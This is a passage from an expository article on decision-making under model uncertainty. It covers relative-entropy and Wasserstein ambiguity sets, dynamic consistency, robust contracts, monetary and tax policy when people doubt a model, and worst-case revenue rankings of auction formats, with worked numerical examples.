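Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, give a stronger reason to use D(P‖Q). They consider all rules that predict expected loss from observed frequencies and whose predictions vary continuously with the data. The planner is disappointed if the chosen decision's true expected loss exceeds the prediction. Whatever the true distribution, the probability of disappointment must fall at least as fast as exp(−rn) as the number of observations n grows. Among the rules that meet this requirement, they look for the one with the lowest predictions.

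The answer follows from Sanov's theorem, a result about unlikely samples. If Q is the true distribution, the probability that n observations have frequencies close to P is roughly exp(−nD(P‖Q)). When D(P‖Q) is below r, this probability is too high for the planner to risk disappointment after seeing P, so the prediction made at P must be at least the expected loss under Q. This applies to every such Q, so the prediction must be at least the worst-case expected loss over the reversed ball of radius r. Without requiring the rule to involve a worst case, Van Parys and colleagues prove that this prediction is also high enough, which makes it the unique best rule when there are finitely many possible outcomes.

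The result depends on requiring the probability of disappointment to fall exponentially as the data grow. With r = 0.0201, exp(−rn) is 13% at 100 observations and about two in a billion at 1,000. However, the prediction stays roughly 0.2 standard deviations above the true expected loss however much data the planner collects. A planner who would accept a fixed 5% chance of disappointment has no reason to tolerate that gap, and should shrink the radius as the data grow. Like a confidence region, the theorem allows only for sampling error.

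For small radii and common outcomes, reversing the arguments makes little difference. It matters for rare and unrecorded outcomes.

| | D(Q‖P) ≤ η | D(P‖Q) ≤ η |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of a bet on a fair coin, η = 0.0201 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| Guarantee of the same bet, η = log 2 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Worst-case chance of a failure with probability 1% under P, η = 0.0201 | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Worst-case chance of an outcome with probability 0 under P, η = 0.0201 | 0 | 2.0% |

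The ball used so far can rule out outcomes that P allows but cannot add new ones, and the reversed ball does the opposite. A bakery that uses the reversed ball can therefore plan for a day with no customers even if there has never been one, as long as it lists such a day as possible. If the list includes outcomes with unlimited losses, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. Among recorded outcomes, the worst-case weights are proportional to p_j/(c − ℓ_j), for a constant c above the largest loss, instead of p_j exp(ℓ_j/λ).

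### Comparing relative entropy with other sets

The choice among smooth divergences seems to matter little in practice. Ben-Tal and colleagues planned the stock of twelve products, each with three possible levels of demand, using either the reversed relative entropy or a divergence equivalent to the Hellinger distance. They evaluated the plans under 10,000 sets of probabilities drawn near the estimates. The two divergences gave different order quantities, but the average profits and the ranges of profit were similar. The planner's goal had a larger effect. When the goal was total profit and the sample was small, the robust plans earned less on average than a plan based on the estimates alone. When the goal was the profit of the worst-performing product, the robust plans earned more on average and avoided large losses.

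The difference is larger for sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn P into Q. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies this in power-system planning. In its small example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 units, with probabilities of 35%, 34%, 30% and 1%. Existing plants can supply 1.5 units. Extra capacity costs 0.4 per unit, generation costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 10. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.15, the worst case moves 7.5 percentage points of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4. The extreme event becomes 8.5 times as likely, and the best amount of extra capacity rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

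Shen and colleagues consider this too cautious. They replace the Wasserstein distance with a mixture of 3% Wasserstein distance and 97% relative entropy. The worst-case probability of the extreme event then falls from 8.5% to 4.79%, because relative entropy penalises large proportional changes.

The improvement depends on how the radii are matched. The distribution that gives the extreme event a probability of 4.79% is only about 0.040 from P by the mixed measure. With a mixed radius of 0.15, that probability would reach about 10%, more than under the Wasserstein set. The same is true of a pure relative-entropy ball, which the example does not include. A ball of radius 0.117, just large enough to contain the Wasserstein worst case, allows a probability of up to 8.8%, while one of radius 0.0201 allows at most 3.6%. Capacity beyond 0.5 is worth its cost when the extreme event has a probability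 above 0.4/9, or 4.4%, so it would be worth adding at 4.79% but not at 3.6%.

Relative entropy does worse when the extreme event is missing from the record. In another version of Shen and colleagues' example, past demand has always been 1, 1.5 or 2. Suppose the planner knows that a demand of 4 is possible. Its worst-case probability is 7.5% under a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.15, but zero under a relative-entropy ball or the mixture, whatever the radius. A planner using relative entropy or the mixture would therefore build nothing to prepare for it.

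Zhang and Wang object that the worst cases in Wasserstein sets are typically discrete distributions, even when the uncertain quantity varies continuously. A relative-entropy ball around a density avoids this, because its worst case, the tilted distribution, also has a density.

### Controllers that are already robust

In *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis*, Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2026) find that the ball leaves the best decision unchanged in linear control with quadratic costs, as it does when minimising the probability of failure. Their controller observes the full state of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and responds in proportion to it. Independent disturbances with mean zero keep pushing the system off course, and their distribution is uncertain.

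With a single source of disturbance, the long-run cost is the variance of the disturbance multiplied by a number that depends only on the controller, so the controller that minimises this number is best whatever the variance. Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues prove that the standard optimal controller also remains optimal with many sources, for relative-entropy, Wasserstein and other sets. Only the guaranteed cost changes. For example, if the disturbance is normal under P and the radius is 0.0201, the worst case raises its variance, and therefore the guaranteed cost, by 31%.

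Doubt does affect the controller when the system can be observed only through noisy measurements. The right weight for each measurement then depends on how the measurement noise compares with the disturbances to the system. Taşkesen and colleagues prove that the best robust controller is still linear in the measurements. The adversary gains nothing by giving the noise a non-zero mean, since the controller could cancel a constant push. Their algorithm repeatedly solves the ordinary control problem and shifts the noise distribution towards the worst case for the current controller. In their tests, it was always faster than a direct method, and the resulting controllers cut worst-case costs significantly while losing almost no performance when the reference distribution was right.

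### Deciding what to learn

In economics, Melo applies the same mathematics to people who choose how much to find out before they act. Models of rational inattention assume that information is costly and that people buy only as much as is worthwhile. The usual cost is c times the mutual information between the state of the world θ and the action, which measures how closely the action tracks the state. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that the best behaviour is then random, with the probability of choosing action a in state θ equal to

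x_a exp(u(a, θ)/c) / Σ_b x_b exp(u(b, θ)/c).

Here u is the payoff and x_a is the probability of choosing a, averaged over states. The person's prior over the states affects behaviour only through x.

Melo lets the prior vary within a ball around a reference prior P and proves that the problem reduces to

max over x of { min over Q in the ball of E_Q[c log Σ_a x_a exp(u(a, θ)/c)] }.

The expression inside the expectation is concave in x, so this is a distributionally robust problem like those described above, with payoffs in place of losses. The formula for choice probabilities still holds, with x now chosen for the worst-case prior. This depends on evaluating the cost of information under the worst-case prior too. Melo contrasts the model with Fabbri's 2024 model, which evaluates that cost under a fixed prior and yields a different choice rule.

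Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad under P. Buying it gives a payoff of 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, not buying gives 0, and c is 0.5. A buyer who trusts P learns enough to buy 88% of good cars and 12% of bad ones. With a radius of 0.0201, the worst-case prior gives a 40% chance of a good car, and the buyer buys 81% of good cars and 7% of bad ones. Once the radius reaches about 0.33, the worst-case chance of a good car is too low for learning to be worthwhile, and the buyer never buys.

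## What changes when decisions, contracts and policies run over time?

The used-car buyer decides once, but many people who doubt a model go on using it for years. A lender watches a borrower, and a government sets taxes in every budget. Information arrives between decisions and may change which distributions the person takes seriously. Someone who maximises expected utility applies Bayes' rule to P and carries on with the original plan. Someone who applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in a relative-entropy ball can end up abandoning the plan whatever the new information turns out to be.

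### Splitting relative entropy across periods

Suppose someone observes X and later Y. The likelihood ratio of Q to P for the pair is the ratio for X multiplied by the ratio for Y given X. Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives the chain rule:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_X‖P_X) + Σ_x q(x) D(Q_{Y|x}‖P_{Y|x}).

Distorting the probabilities of what follows x adds to relative entropy only in proportion to q(x), the probability that Q gives to x.

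For plans with no end date, economists usually discount. Let D_t be the relative entropy, given what has happened by date t, of Q's probabilities for the next period with respect to P's. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, define the relative entropy still to come as

r_t = D_t + βE_Q[r_{t+1}],

where β is the discount factor. An opponent who lowers the chance of heads to 0.4 on every toss of a fair coin uses 0.0201 per toss. Over an endless series the total is infinite without discounting, but only about 0.40 if β is 0.95. Hansen and colleagues want to allow lasting distortions like this one. If they admitted only alternatives that stay close to P over the whole infinite future, forecasts under those alternatives would eventually merge with forecasts under P, and the fear of misspecification would fade.

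The chain rule also lets the opponent pay the penalty one period at a time. If u_t is the payoff at date t, the value of a plan is

V_t = u_t + β min over Q of { E_Q[V_{t+1}] + λD_t } = u_t − βλ log E_P[exp(−V_{t+1}/λ)].

This is the recursive form of multiplier preferences, and it never gives the person a reason to change plans. In the calculation made at the start, the damage the opponent does after x and the penalty for doing it are both weighted by q(x). The weight cancels, so the opponent's best distortion after x is the same whether the person works it out in advance or after reaching x.

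### One budget and a change of mind

Suppose instead that the ball is fixed at the start. A fair coin will be tossed twice, and a ball of radius 0.0201 surrounds the joint distribution of both tosses. After the first toss, the person will choose between a bet that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads and a sure 0.38. Seen from the start, the plan to bet guarantees an expected payoff of 0.40, because the opponent does the most harm by using all the relative entropy on the second toss. This is more than 0.38, so the person plans to bet.

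When the first toss lands heads, the person applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the ball. One of them gave heads a chance of 0.49 on the first toss and left the second toss undistorted after tails. This left more relative entropy for distorting the second toss after heads, where the chance of heads can be as low as 0.358, so the person takes the sure 0.38. The same would have happened after tails, so the person could have known from the start that they would abandon the plan after the first toss.

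The problem gets worse as events accumulate. If a history has probability p under P, the cheapest way to have relative entropy R after it costs −log(1 − p + p exp(−R)), by the formula for the penalised value. Setting this cost equal to η gives the largest possible R:

R = −log[1 − (1 − exp(−η))/p].

The table applies the formula to a ball of radius 0.0201 around a longer series of tosses.

| Tosses already seen | Probability of the history under P | Largest relative entropy for the next toss | Lowest chance of heads on the next toss |
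|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.174 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.384 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.016 | 0 |

After any five tosses, the person considers it possible that the next toss is certain to land tails. After six, there is no limit on R. Hansen and Sargent describe this extreme case, in which an opponent who can give the observed event a probability of zero can distort everything that follows it without limit, and the later decision becomes degenerate. At a radius of 0.0201, this applies to any event with a probability below about 2% under P. If people observe something continuous, such as a price, every exact value has probability zero, so the limit disappears after the first observation.

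### The case for rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, avoid such reversals by restricting the set of priors. The coin example violates their central axiom, dynamic consistency. Under this axiom, if two plans agree up to today, and tomorrow the person will find one at least as good as the other whatever happens, then the person must find it at least as good today.

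If a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms holds at every date and after every event, preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set of priors is rectangular and the person updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set is built from a set of next-step probabilities for each date and history, and it contains every prior that can be formed by combining them. For example, if the set contains two priors over a pair of coin tosses, it must also contain the prior that takes its probabilities for the first toss from one and for the second toss from the other.

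Epstein and Schneider give several reasons for wanting dynamic consistency. If a person's rankings at different dates conflict, the rankings alone do not determine what the person does, so an economist has to add a theory of how earlier and later selves settle the conflict. There is also no agreement about how to update a set of priors, and dynamic consistency yields a single rule. The theorem also closely parallels a familiar result about expected utility, that dynamic consistency holds exactly when the person uses Bayes' rule.

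However, making a set rectangular can lead people to act as if they were unsure of a probability they know. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 green. Someone draws a ball and first learns whether it is green. The chance of red is exactly one third whatever the mix of blue and green. But the chance of green runs from 1/6 to 1/2, and the chance of red once green is ruled out runs from 0.4 to 0.67. A rectangular set must allow every combination of values from these two ranges, so the chance of red now runs from 0.2 to 0.56, even though it is the only one of the three probabilities that the description of the urn fixes.

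Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be limiting. They also distinguish the distributions that a person believes possible from the larger set that represents the person's preferences, so the larger set can include distributions that the person does not believe possible.

### Hansen and Sargent's reply

The smallest rectangular set that contains a relative-entropy ball is much larger than the ball. It includes every way of joining the one-step pieces listed in the table of coin tosses, so it contains a process that is certain to land tails on the sixth toss. At the start, a person with this set therefore values a bet on heads at the sixth toss at zero and would take a sure 0.01 instead, even though the bet has an expected payoff of at least 0.40 under every distribution in the original ball.

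Hansen and Sargent pointed out in 2001 that, in general, a set with a separate limit on relative entropy in each period can contain the original ball only if those limits are infinite. They considered the resulting set too large to be interesting. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2022), Hansen and Sargent add an argument based on admissibility. A plan is inadmissible if another does at least as well under every model the person considers possible and better under some. The sure 0.01 is inadmissible in this sense. They conclude that maxmin expected utility cannot in general deliver both dynamic consistency and admissibility when people measure misspecification by relative entropy.

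A modeller can instead start from a rectangular set by capping D_t separately at each date. This avoids the degenerate problem but describes a different doubt, because the opponent can no longer save relative entropy for the date when it would do the most harm.

Hansen and Sargent's own remedy for the ball is to track how much of the entropy budget the opponent has left. If the original plan is to bet on the second toss, the worst case leaves a budget of 0.0201 after either result of the first. A person who starts from that budget and doesn't revise the probabilities of the first toss still values the bet at 0.40 and keeps to the plan. Hansen and Sargent see "very little appeal" in distorting the probabilities of events that have already happened. They accept that their approach needs a form of commitment, because the person must later use a budget set earlier. Given that budget, the ranking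 does not depend on earlier dates or on events that did not occur.

Tracking the remaining budget complicates the calculation, but λ can replace it. In the worst case, one more unit of relative entropy does the same damage at every date and after every event, because otherwise the opponent would shift some to where it does more damage. The person can therefore find λ once, at the start, and use the recursive penalty from then on. Hansen and colleagues prove that the two formulations lead to the same decisions over time when λ matches the initial budget.

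The reply is persuasive about the coin. After either result of the first toss, the person gives up the bet for fear of distributions that distort the second toss mainly after that result, so the feared distributions differ between the two cases. By the chain rule, no distribution in the ball lowers the chance of heads on the second toss below 0.40 after both results, so none supports giving up the bet in both cases. But the reply defends only a plan and a budget that were chosen together. Someone who joins the problem halfway through, with no inherited budget, needs another way to decide how much doubt is left.

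### Structured models over time

The two approaches can work together if each deals with a different doubt. Hansen and Sargent's 2022 framework uses a rectangular set for structured models, the explicit theories introduced earlier, whose parameters may drift in unknown ways. A growth rate that may take any value between 1% and 3% each year, regardless of its value the year before, gives a rectangular set without any enlargement. A penalty then covers the fear that all these models are wrong. In discrete time, with S_t for the structured probabilities of the next step, such a criterion is

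V_t = u_t + β min over P_t in S_t of { −λ log E_{P_t}[exp(−V_{t+1}/λ)] }.

If a coin's chance of heads can vary between 0.4 and 0.6 from toss to toss, a bet on the next toss is still worth 0.35, the value found earlier for urn B, whatever the previous results, so planning ahead and deciding on the spot give the same answer.

This separation also preserves a check that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, which is that a worst-case rule is reasonable only if the prior that makes it optimal is reasonable. If the rectangular set contains only structured models that the person finds plausible, the worst of them can pass this test. A model in which a coin is certain to land tails on its sixth toss would fail it.

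### A contract with a doubtful investor

Contracts raise a further question, because at least two people are involved and they may not share the same doubts. Miao and Rivera (2016), in *Robust Contracts in Continuous Time*, study an entrepreneur (the agent) who has a project but no money, and an investor (the principal) who pays for it. Over a short time dt, the project produces cash

dY = μa dt + σ dB.

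Here a is 1 if the agent works and 0 if the agent shirks, and dB is a normal shock with mean zero and variance dt. The investor sees the cash but not the effort. Shirking gives the agent a private benefit of bμ per unit of time, with b between 0 and 1. The investor and the agent are both risk-neutral, but the agent is more impatient, with a discount rate γ higher than the investor's rate r. The agent has no wealth, so pay cannot be negative. If the project ends, the investor recovers L and the agent gets nothing.

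The agent trusts this description, but the investor suspects that its drift is wrong. Under an alternative Q, average cash flow is μa + σh instead of μa. The volatility σ stays the same, because alternatives with finite relative entropy can change the drift of such a process but not its volatility. A shift of h adds relative entropy at a rate of h²/2, and the opponent incurs a penalty at a rate of λh²/2.

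The contract tracks W, the discounted future pay (and any private benefit) that the agent expects. W rises with good cash flow and falls with bad, moving by φ per unit of dB. An agent who shirks gains bμ per unit of time, but the lost cash flow μ reduces W by φμ/σ. The agent therefore works if φ is at least bσ, which is the incentive constraint. The investor pays the agent only when W reaches an upper threshold and ends the project when W falls to zero.

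### The worst-case drift and the incentive constraint

Let F(W) be the investor's value and F′ its slope. A unit shock changes the investor's position by σ through the cash itself and by φF′ through the promise to the agent. The opponent minimises h(σ + φF′) + λh²/2, so the worst-case shift is

h = −(σ + φF′)/λ,

and it costs the investor (σ + φF′)²/(2λ) per unit of time. The investor's pessimism is thus proportional to the investor's exposure. In Miao and Rivera's main example, μ is 10, σ is 5, r is 0.10 and λ is 20. If the investor bore all the risk of a project that never ended and owed the agent nothing, h would be −0.25. Average cash flow would be 8.75 in the worst case, and the value of the project would fall from 100 to 93.75. (This is more than 87.5, the value of 8.75 a year for ever, because the investor's value includes the penalty that the opponent pays.) If the unit of time is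 a year, ten years of data would still leave a detection error of about 35%, so this is a fear that experience would be slow to dispel.

Without doubt, the investor sets φ at its minimum, bσ. Any more would make W more volatile and raise the chance that it falls to zero and ends a worthwhile project. Doubt gives the investor a reason to go further. When W is high, F′ is negative, because promising the agent another dollar makes the investor worse off. With a larger φ, good cash flow then comes with a more expensive promise and bad cash flow with a cheaper one. The investor's position varies less, and the opponent can do less damage. The best choice is

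φ = max{ σF′/(λF″ − F′²), bσ },

as long as λF″ − F′² is negative. Wherever F′ is positive, the first term is negative, so the incentive constraint binds. At the payout threshold, F′ is −1 and F″ is 0, which gives φ = σ. The agent then bears all the risk and h is zero. In the example, where b is 0.2, φ stays at 1 while W is low and rises to 5 at the threshold. An observer who assumed that pay depends on performance only to prevent shirking would greatly overestimate how tempting it is for this agent to shirk.

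Strong doubt can also make F convex near W = 0, as in Miao and Rivera's example with μ = 5, L = 0 and λ = 6. The investor then prefers a lottery that either ends the project at once or gives the agent a higher W. Convexity also means that the investor's robust decision can't be read as maximising expected utility under the worst-case distribution. If h were fixed first, an investor with a convex F would want φ to be infinite. The investor limits φ here because the opponent can respond to it.

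### Cash reserves, debt and equity

The firm can carry out the contract with ordinary securities. The agent holds a fraction b of the shares, and outside investors hold the rest and the firm's debt. The firm keeps cash reserves of M = W/b in a bank account, so reserves run out exactly when the contract would end the project. The debt pays a coupon of μ − (γ − r)M per unit of time, and all shareholders receive regular dividends when reserves reach their upper threshold.

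When the incentive constraint binds, no further payment is needed. When φ exceeds bσ, reserves must move more than the cash flow does to keep pace with W. Outside shareholders make up the difference through a payment of (σ − φ/b) dB, which Miao and Rivera call a special dividend. Because φ/b exceeds σ in this case, outside shareholders put cash in after good news and take cash out after bad news. At the payout threshold in the example, they inject $4 for every $1 by which cash flow exceeds expectations.

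Miao and Rivera connect this with evidence that firms with plentiful cash smooth their dividends most. They also derive asset prices by treating the investor as representative of the market. If the investor did not doubt the model, shares would earn no premium, because everyone is risk-neutral. When the investor does doubt it, the market price of uncertainty is −h, and in their examples the expected premium is high for firms with low reserves and falls to zero at the payout threshold. They warn against reading too much into comparisons between firms, since the prices come from a contract between one investor and one agent.

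### Why a penalty and not a set

Miao and Rivera chose the penalty because relative entropy is linked to statistical detection and the penalty is easy to work with. An alternative is a set in which h may take any value between −k and k at every moment. This caps the rate of relative entropy at k²/2, so the set is rectangular. Miao and Rivera (2016) also solve this version in the *Supplement to “Robust Contracts in Continuous Time”*. The incentive constraint again binds when W is low, and the agent again bears all the risk at the payout threshold. So the finding that doubt can lead to stronger incentives than effort requires does not depend on the penalty.

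The worst-case drift does depend on whether the model uses the set or the penalty. With the set, the opponent chooses h = −k whenever the investor has anything to lose from bad cash flow. The investor may therefore remove all exposure before W reaches the threshold, whereas in the main example with the penalty this happens only at the threshold. With the set, the price of uncertainty also stays at k until exposure is removed, whereas with the penalty it rises as reserves run down. So the prediction that distress raises the price of uncertainty comes partly from the choice of preferences. The set also makes F concave everywhere, which rules out the lotteries, and makes the model much harder to solve numerically.

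The supplement also considers a risk-averse investor with no doubts, who has exponential utility with risk aversion α and can borrow and save. If αr = 1/λ, this investor's contract pays the agent and ends the project at exactly the same times as the doubtful investor's. In the main example this requires α = 0.5. The two investors consume differently, and the risk-averse one never wants a random termination. But someone who saw only the contract's payments and end date could not tell them apart, just as nobody could tell the doubtful seller from the risk-averse one by looking at prices.

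### Monetary policy when the public may misjudge it

In Miao and Rivera's contract, the person with doubts distorts their own beliefs. A policymaker also worries about the public's beliefs, because what the public expects of future policy affects what policy can achieve today. *Doubts about the model and optimal policy* (Karantounias, 2023) lists Michael Woodford's 2010 analysis of a central bank that trusts its own model but is unsure what price setters will believe.

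In Woodford's economy, inflation rises with output, with the inflation that price setters expect next period, and with random shocks that raise costs. The bank wants to keep both inflation and output close to their targets. Price setters may hold any beliefs, but the bank's imaginary opponent, who chooses those beliefs, incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of discounted relative entropy between them and the bank's. This penalty replaces a fixed bound on relative entropy. The bank prepares for the beliefs that would most harm its own objective, measuring that harm with its own probabilities.

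Suppose the bank commits itself to inflation of p₀ + p₁w next period, where w is a standard normal shock to costs. In the worst case, price setters get the mean of w wrong by m. The opponent incurs a penalty of λm²/2 for this error, which moves expected inflation by p₁m. If p₁ were zero, inflation would be fully predictable, and no beliefs with finite relative entropy could get it wrong. When p₁ is larger, the same error moves expected inflation more, and if p₁ is above a certain size, the bank's worst-case loss has no limit. The bank therefore lets inflation respond less to cost shocks than it would under rational expectations.

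Among policies that are linear in the shocks, the best one has the form

π_t = ρπ_{t−1} + p₁w_t − ρsw_{t−1},

where π is inflation, s is the standard deviation of the cost shock and ρ is between 0 and 1. Adding up the effects of one shock over all later periods changes the price level by (p₁ − ρs)/(1 − ρ). With rational expectations, p₁ equals ρs, so prices eventually return to where they would have been. With doubt, p₁ is smaller than ρs, and the bank commits itself to bringing prices down further than the shock raised them. In one of Woodford's examples, the final fall is about twice the initial rise. The doubt also raises ρ, so the response lasts longer. It leaves the long-run inflation target at zero.

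Woodford finds that a central bank gains more from commitment when it cannot count on the public's understanding. Without commitment, price setters in the worst case expect more inflation after a bad cost shock, and the bank responds by letting inflation rise more than it would under rational expectations. If shocks are large enough, no stable linear policy exists without commitment.

*Robustly Optimal Monetary Policy in a Microfounded New Keynesian Model* removes the limitation to linear policies. The bank can carry out the resulting policy by committing to a target that involves only inflation and a measure of the output gap. It should again resist surprise increases in inflation more than it would if the public had rational expectations.

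### Taxes when households doubt the model

*Managing pessimistic expectations and fiscal policy* (Karantounias, 2013) reverses the roles. The government fully trusts a model of its future spending, and households doubt it. Households use the recursive penalty, so they give more weight than the model does to futures in which their utility is low, typically those with high public spending. The government can predict this pessimism, since it follows from the households' worst case. It pays for its spending with a tax on labour income and with debt whose repayment can depend on its later spending.

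Two motives shape the tax rate. The government prefers to tax more heavily in events that it thinks less likely than households do, which favours higher taxes in bad times because households exaggerate the chance of bad times. It also uses taxes to influence the price of its debt. Households pay more for debt that is repaid in events they consider likely, and taxes change these beliefs by affecting households' utility, which determines the tilt in their beliefs.

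Suppose good and bad times are equally likely under the model, household utility is 1 in good times and 0 in bad times, and λ is 2.47. Households then give good times a probability of 0.40. If the government raises taxes in good times so that utility there falls to 0.8, the probability rises to 0.42. With constant marginal utility, and ignoring discounting, a promise to pay 100 in good times then sells for 42 instead of 40. A government that has arranged to repay most of its debt in good times benefits from the higher price, which gives it a reason to raise taxes in those times.

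These motives typically pull in opposite directions, and together they make tax rates persistent. *Managing expectations and fiscal policy* contrasts this with the standard model of Lucas and Stokey (1983), where taxes do not depend on history if the government can issue a full range of state-contingent debt and its spending depends only on the previous level. When households doubt the probability model, both taxes and debt depend on history.

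In his later paper, Karantounias lets the government doubt the model too, and uses detection errors to choose how much each side doubts it. Both sides fear bad times, but the price motive depends on which promises households value most after allowing for marginal utility. These are usually promises to repay in good times, in which case the government gains by making households less pessimistic. It gains by making them more pessimistic only if utility is sharply curved, labour supply responds little to wages and debt is several times output.

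The tax rule depends on how much the government doubts the model compared with households. If it doubts the model more than they do, both motives lead it to lower taxes in bad times and raise them in good times. If it is slightly more confident than households, the price motive is still stronger and taxes follow the same pattern. If it is much more confident, it raises taxes in bad times, because it thinks households exaggerate the chance of having to pay them.

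## Which auction earns the most in the worst case when the seller is unsure?

Like the tax problem, an auction often has one side that trusts a model the other side doubts. Bidders who deal in a market every day may know how their rivals' values are distributed, while a seller who enters it once has only a rough estimate. Baik and Hwang study two bidders who trust the reference distribution P and a seller who considers a whole set of distributions around it. This keeps the problem simple, because the bids depend only on P and not on the seller's doubts.

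Let t(v, w) be what a bidder with value v pays when the rival's value is w. The seller's revenue is t(v, w) + t(w, v), and an auction's guarantee is its lowest expected revenue over all the joint distributions in the seller's set. Under P, the values are independent and come from the same distribution, so by revenue equivalence the four formats introduced at the start earn the same on average. Any difference between their guarantees comes only from the seller's uncertainty about P.

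### Why the worst belief favours low values

The comparison relies on the seller's set of distributions being rearrangement invariant, which means that it contains every rearrangement of each of its members. A rearrangement of a distribution Q reassigns the values of the likelihood ratio of Q to P among the states, keeping the probability of each value under P the same. For example, suppose a low, a middle and a high state are equally likely under P, and Q gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The rearrangements of Q are the six ways of assigning those three numbers to the three states.

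A relative-entropy ball has this property because D(Q‖P) is the average of m log m under P, and that average doesn't depend on which states have which likelihood ratios. The same reasoning applies to balls based on other divergences of this type and to sets that bound m above and below, including the contamination set.

If revenue is 1, 2 and 3 in the three states, the original Q gives an expected revenue of 1.8. The rearrangement with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 1.7, the lowest of the six, because it puts the largest probability on the lowest revenue and the smallest on the highest. Baik and Hwang prove the general version as their first theorem. If revenue rises with each bidder's value, the search for the worst case can leave out every Q except those whose likelihood ratio falls, or at least never rises, as either value increases. (They also assume that no single level of revenue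 has positive probability under P.)

For a relative-entropy ball, exponential tilting already gives this answer, since the worst-case m falls as revenue rises. The theorem is useful because it applies to all rearrangement-invariant sets, and because knowing only that m is decreasing is enough to rank auctions.

### Comparing payments against weak and strong rivals

Take a bidder with value v and compare what two auctions, X and Y, collect from this bidder as the rival's value w varies. Baik and Hwang's second theorem has two conditions:

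- **Weak single crossing.** For each v there is a threshold such that X collects at least as much as Y when w is below it, and at most as much when w is above it.
- **Reference revenue.** Under P, X collects at least as much on average as Y from a bidder with each value v.

If both hold, X has at least as high a guarantee as Y. To see why, write Δ(w) for the extra amount that X collects and ŵ for the threshold. Since m falls with w, the product (m(w) − m(ŵ))Δ(w) is never negative. Below the threshold both factors are positive or zero, and above it both are negative or zero. Averaging over w under P gives

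E_P[mΔ] ≥ m(ŵ) E_P[Δ] ≥ 0.

So X earns at least as much as Y under every Q with a decreasing likelihood ratio, including the Q that is worst for X. Y's guarantee is at most Y's revenue under that Q, so it is also at most X's guarantee.

Revenue equivalence guarantees the second condition, so only the crossing needs checking. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, a bidder with value 0.6 who wins pays 0.30 in the first-price auction and the rival's value in the second-price auction. The first-price auction therefore collects more from this bidder when the rival's value is below 0.30 and less when it is between 0.30 and 0.60. When the rival wins, this bidder pays nothing in either auction.

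The table shows what happens if the bidders choose the bids that are optimal under P but both values come from the density used earlier for the posted price. That density is 1.2 below 0.5 and 0.8 above it. If the values came from P, every entry in the second column would be 0.18 and every entry in the third would be 0.333.

| Format | Expected payment at value 0.6 | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
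| First-price | 0.204 | 0.307 |
| Second-price | 0.194 | 0.287 |
| All-pay | 0.180 | 0.283 |
| War of attrition | 0.155 | 0.242 |

The bidder with value 0.6 wins more often against weaker rivals, and each win in the first-price auction brings the seller 0.30. Total revenue still falls because high values have become less common. In the war of attrition, the seller loses revenue both because high values are less common and because a bidder who has one tends to stop paying sooner, when a weak rival drops out early.

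### The ranking of the four formats

The third theorem applies this test to the four formats. The first-price auction guarantees at least as much as the second-price and all-pay auctions, and each of these guarantees at least as much as the war of attrition. The comparison between the second-price auction and the war of attrition also requires that vf(v)/(1 − F(v)) rise with v, where F is the distribution function of a bidder's value and f is its density. This condition is a weaker form of a common assumption about the hazard rate f/(1 − F), and it holds for every distribution F(v) = v^a with a > 0.

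Bids in the war of attrition start below the bidder's value and grow without limit as the value approaches its maximum. The condition ensures that they cross the bidder's value only once, at about 0.80 when values are uniform. A bidder with value 0.6 therefore pays more in the second-price auction against any weaker rival, and more in the war of attrition against any stronger one.

Baik and Hwang attribute the ranking to two features of the payment rules. If a bidder pays the rival's bid instead of their own, the payment rises with the rival's value, which lowers the guarantee. This is why the second-price auction does worse than the first-price auction, and the war of attrition worse than the all-pay auction. If losers also have to pay, part of the revenue arrives only when the rival's value is high, which lowers the guarantee too. This is why the all-pay auction does worse than the first-price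 auction, and the war of attrition worse than the second-price auction. (One sentence of their discussion puts the war of attrition above the second-price auction, but their theorem, its proof and the calculations here all have the opposite order.)

The second feature can be present to different degrees. In a contest where the winner pays their full bid and the loser pays a fixed fraction of theirs, the guarantee falls as that fraction rises. If the loser pays half, a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.225, compared with 0.30 in the first-price auction and 0.18 in the all-pay auction.

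### How large the differences are

The table below gives the guarantees for uniform values and a radius of 0.02 for the joint distribution. The small-radius rule is the mean minus √(2η) standard deviations, and the last column is explained after the table.

| Format | Variance of revenue under P | Small-radius rule | Exact guarantee | Penalised value at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1/72 | 0.310 | 0.309 | 0.326 |
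| All-pay | 2/45 | 0.291 | 0.292 | 0.312 |
| Second-price | 1/18 | 0.286 | 0.287 | 0.307 |
| War of attrition | 1/3 | 0.218 | 0.232 | 0.233 |

The rule is accurate for three formats but underestimates the worst-case revenue of the war of attrition. Much of that auction's variance comes from rare, very high revenues when both bidders have high values, and an opponent can't lower expected revenue much by making those rarer still.

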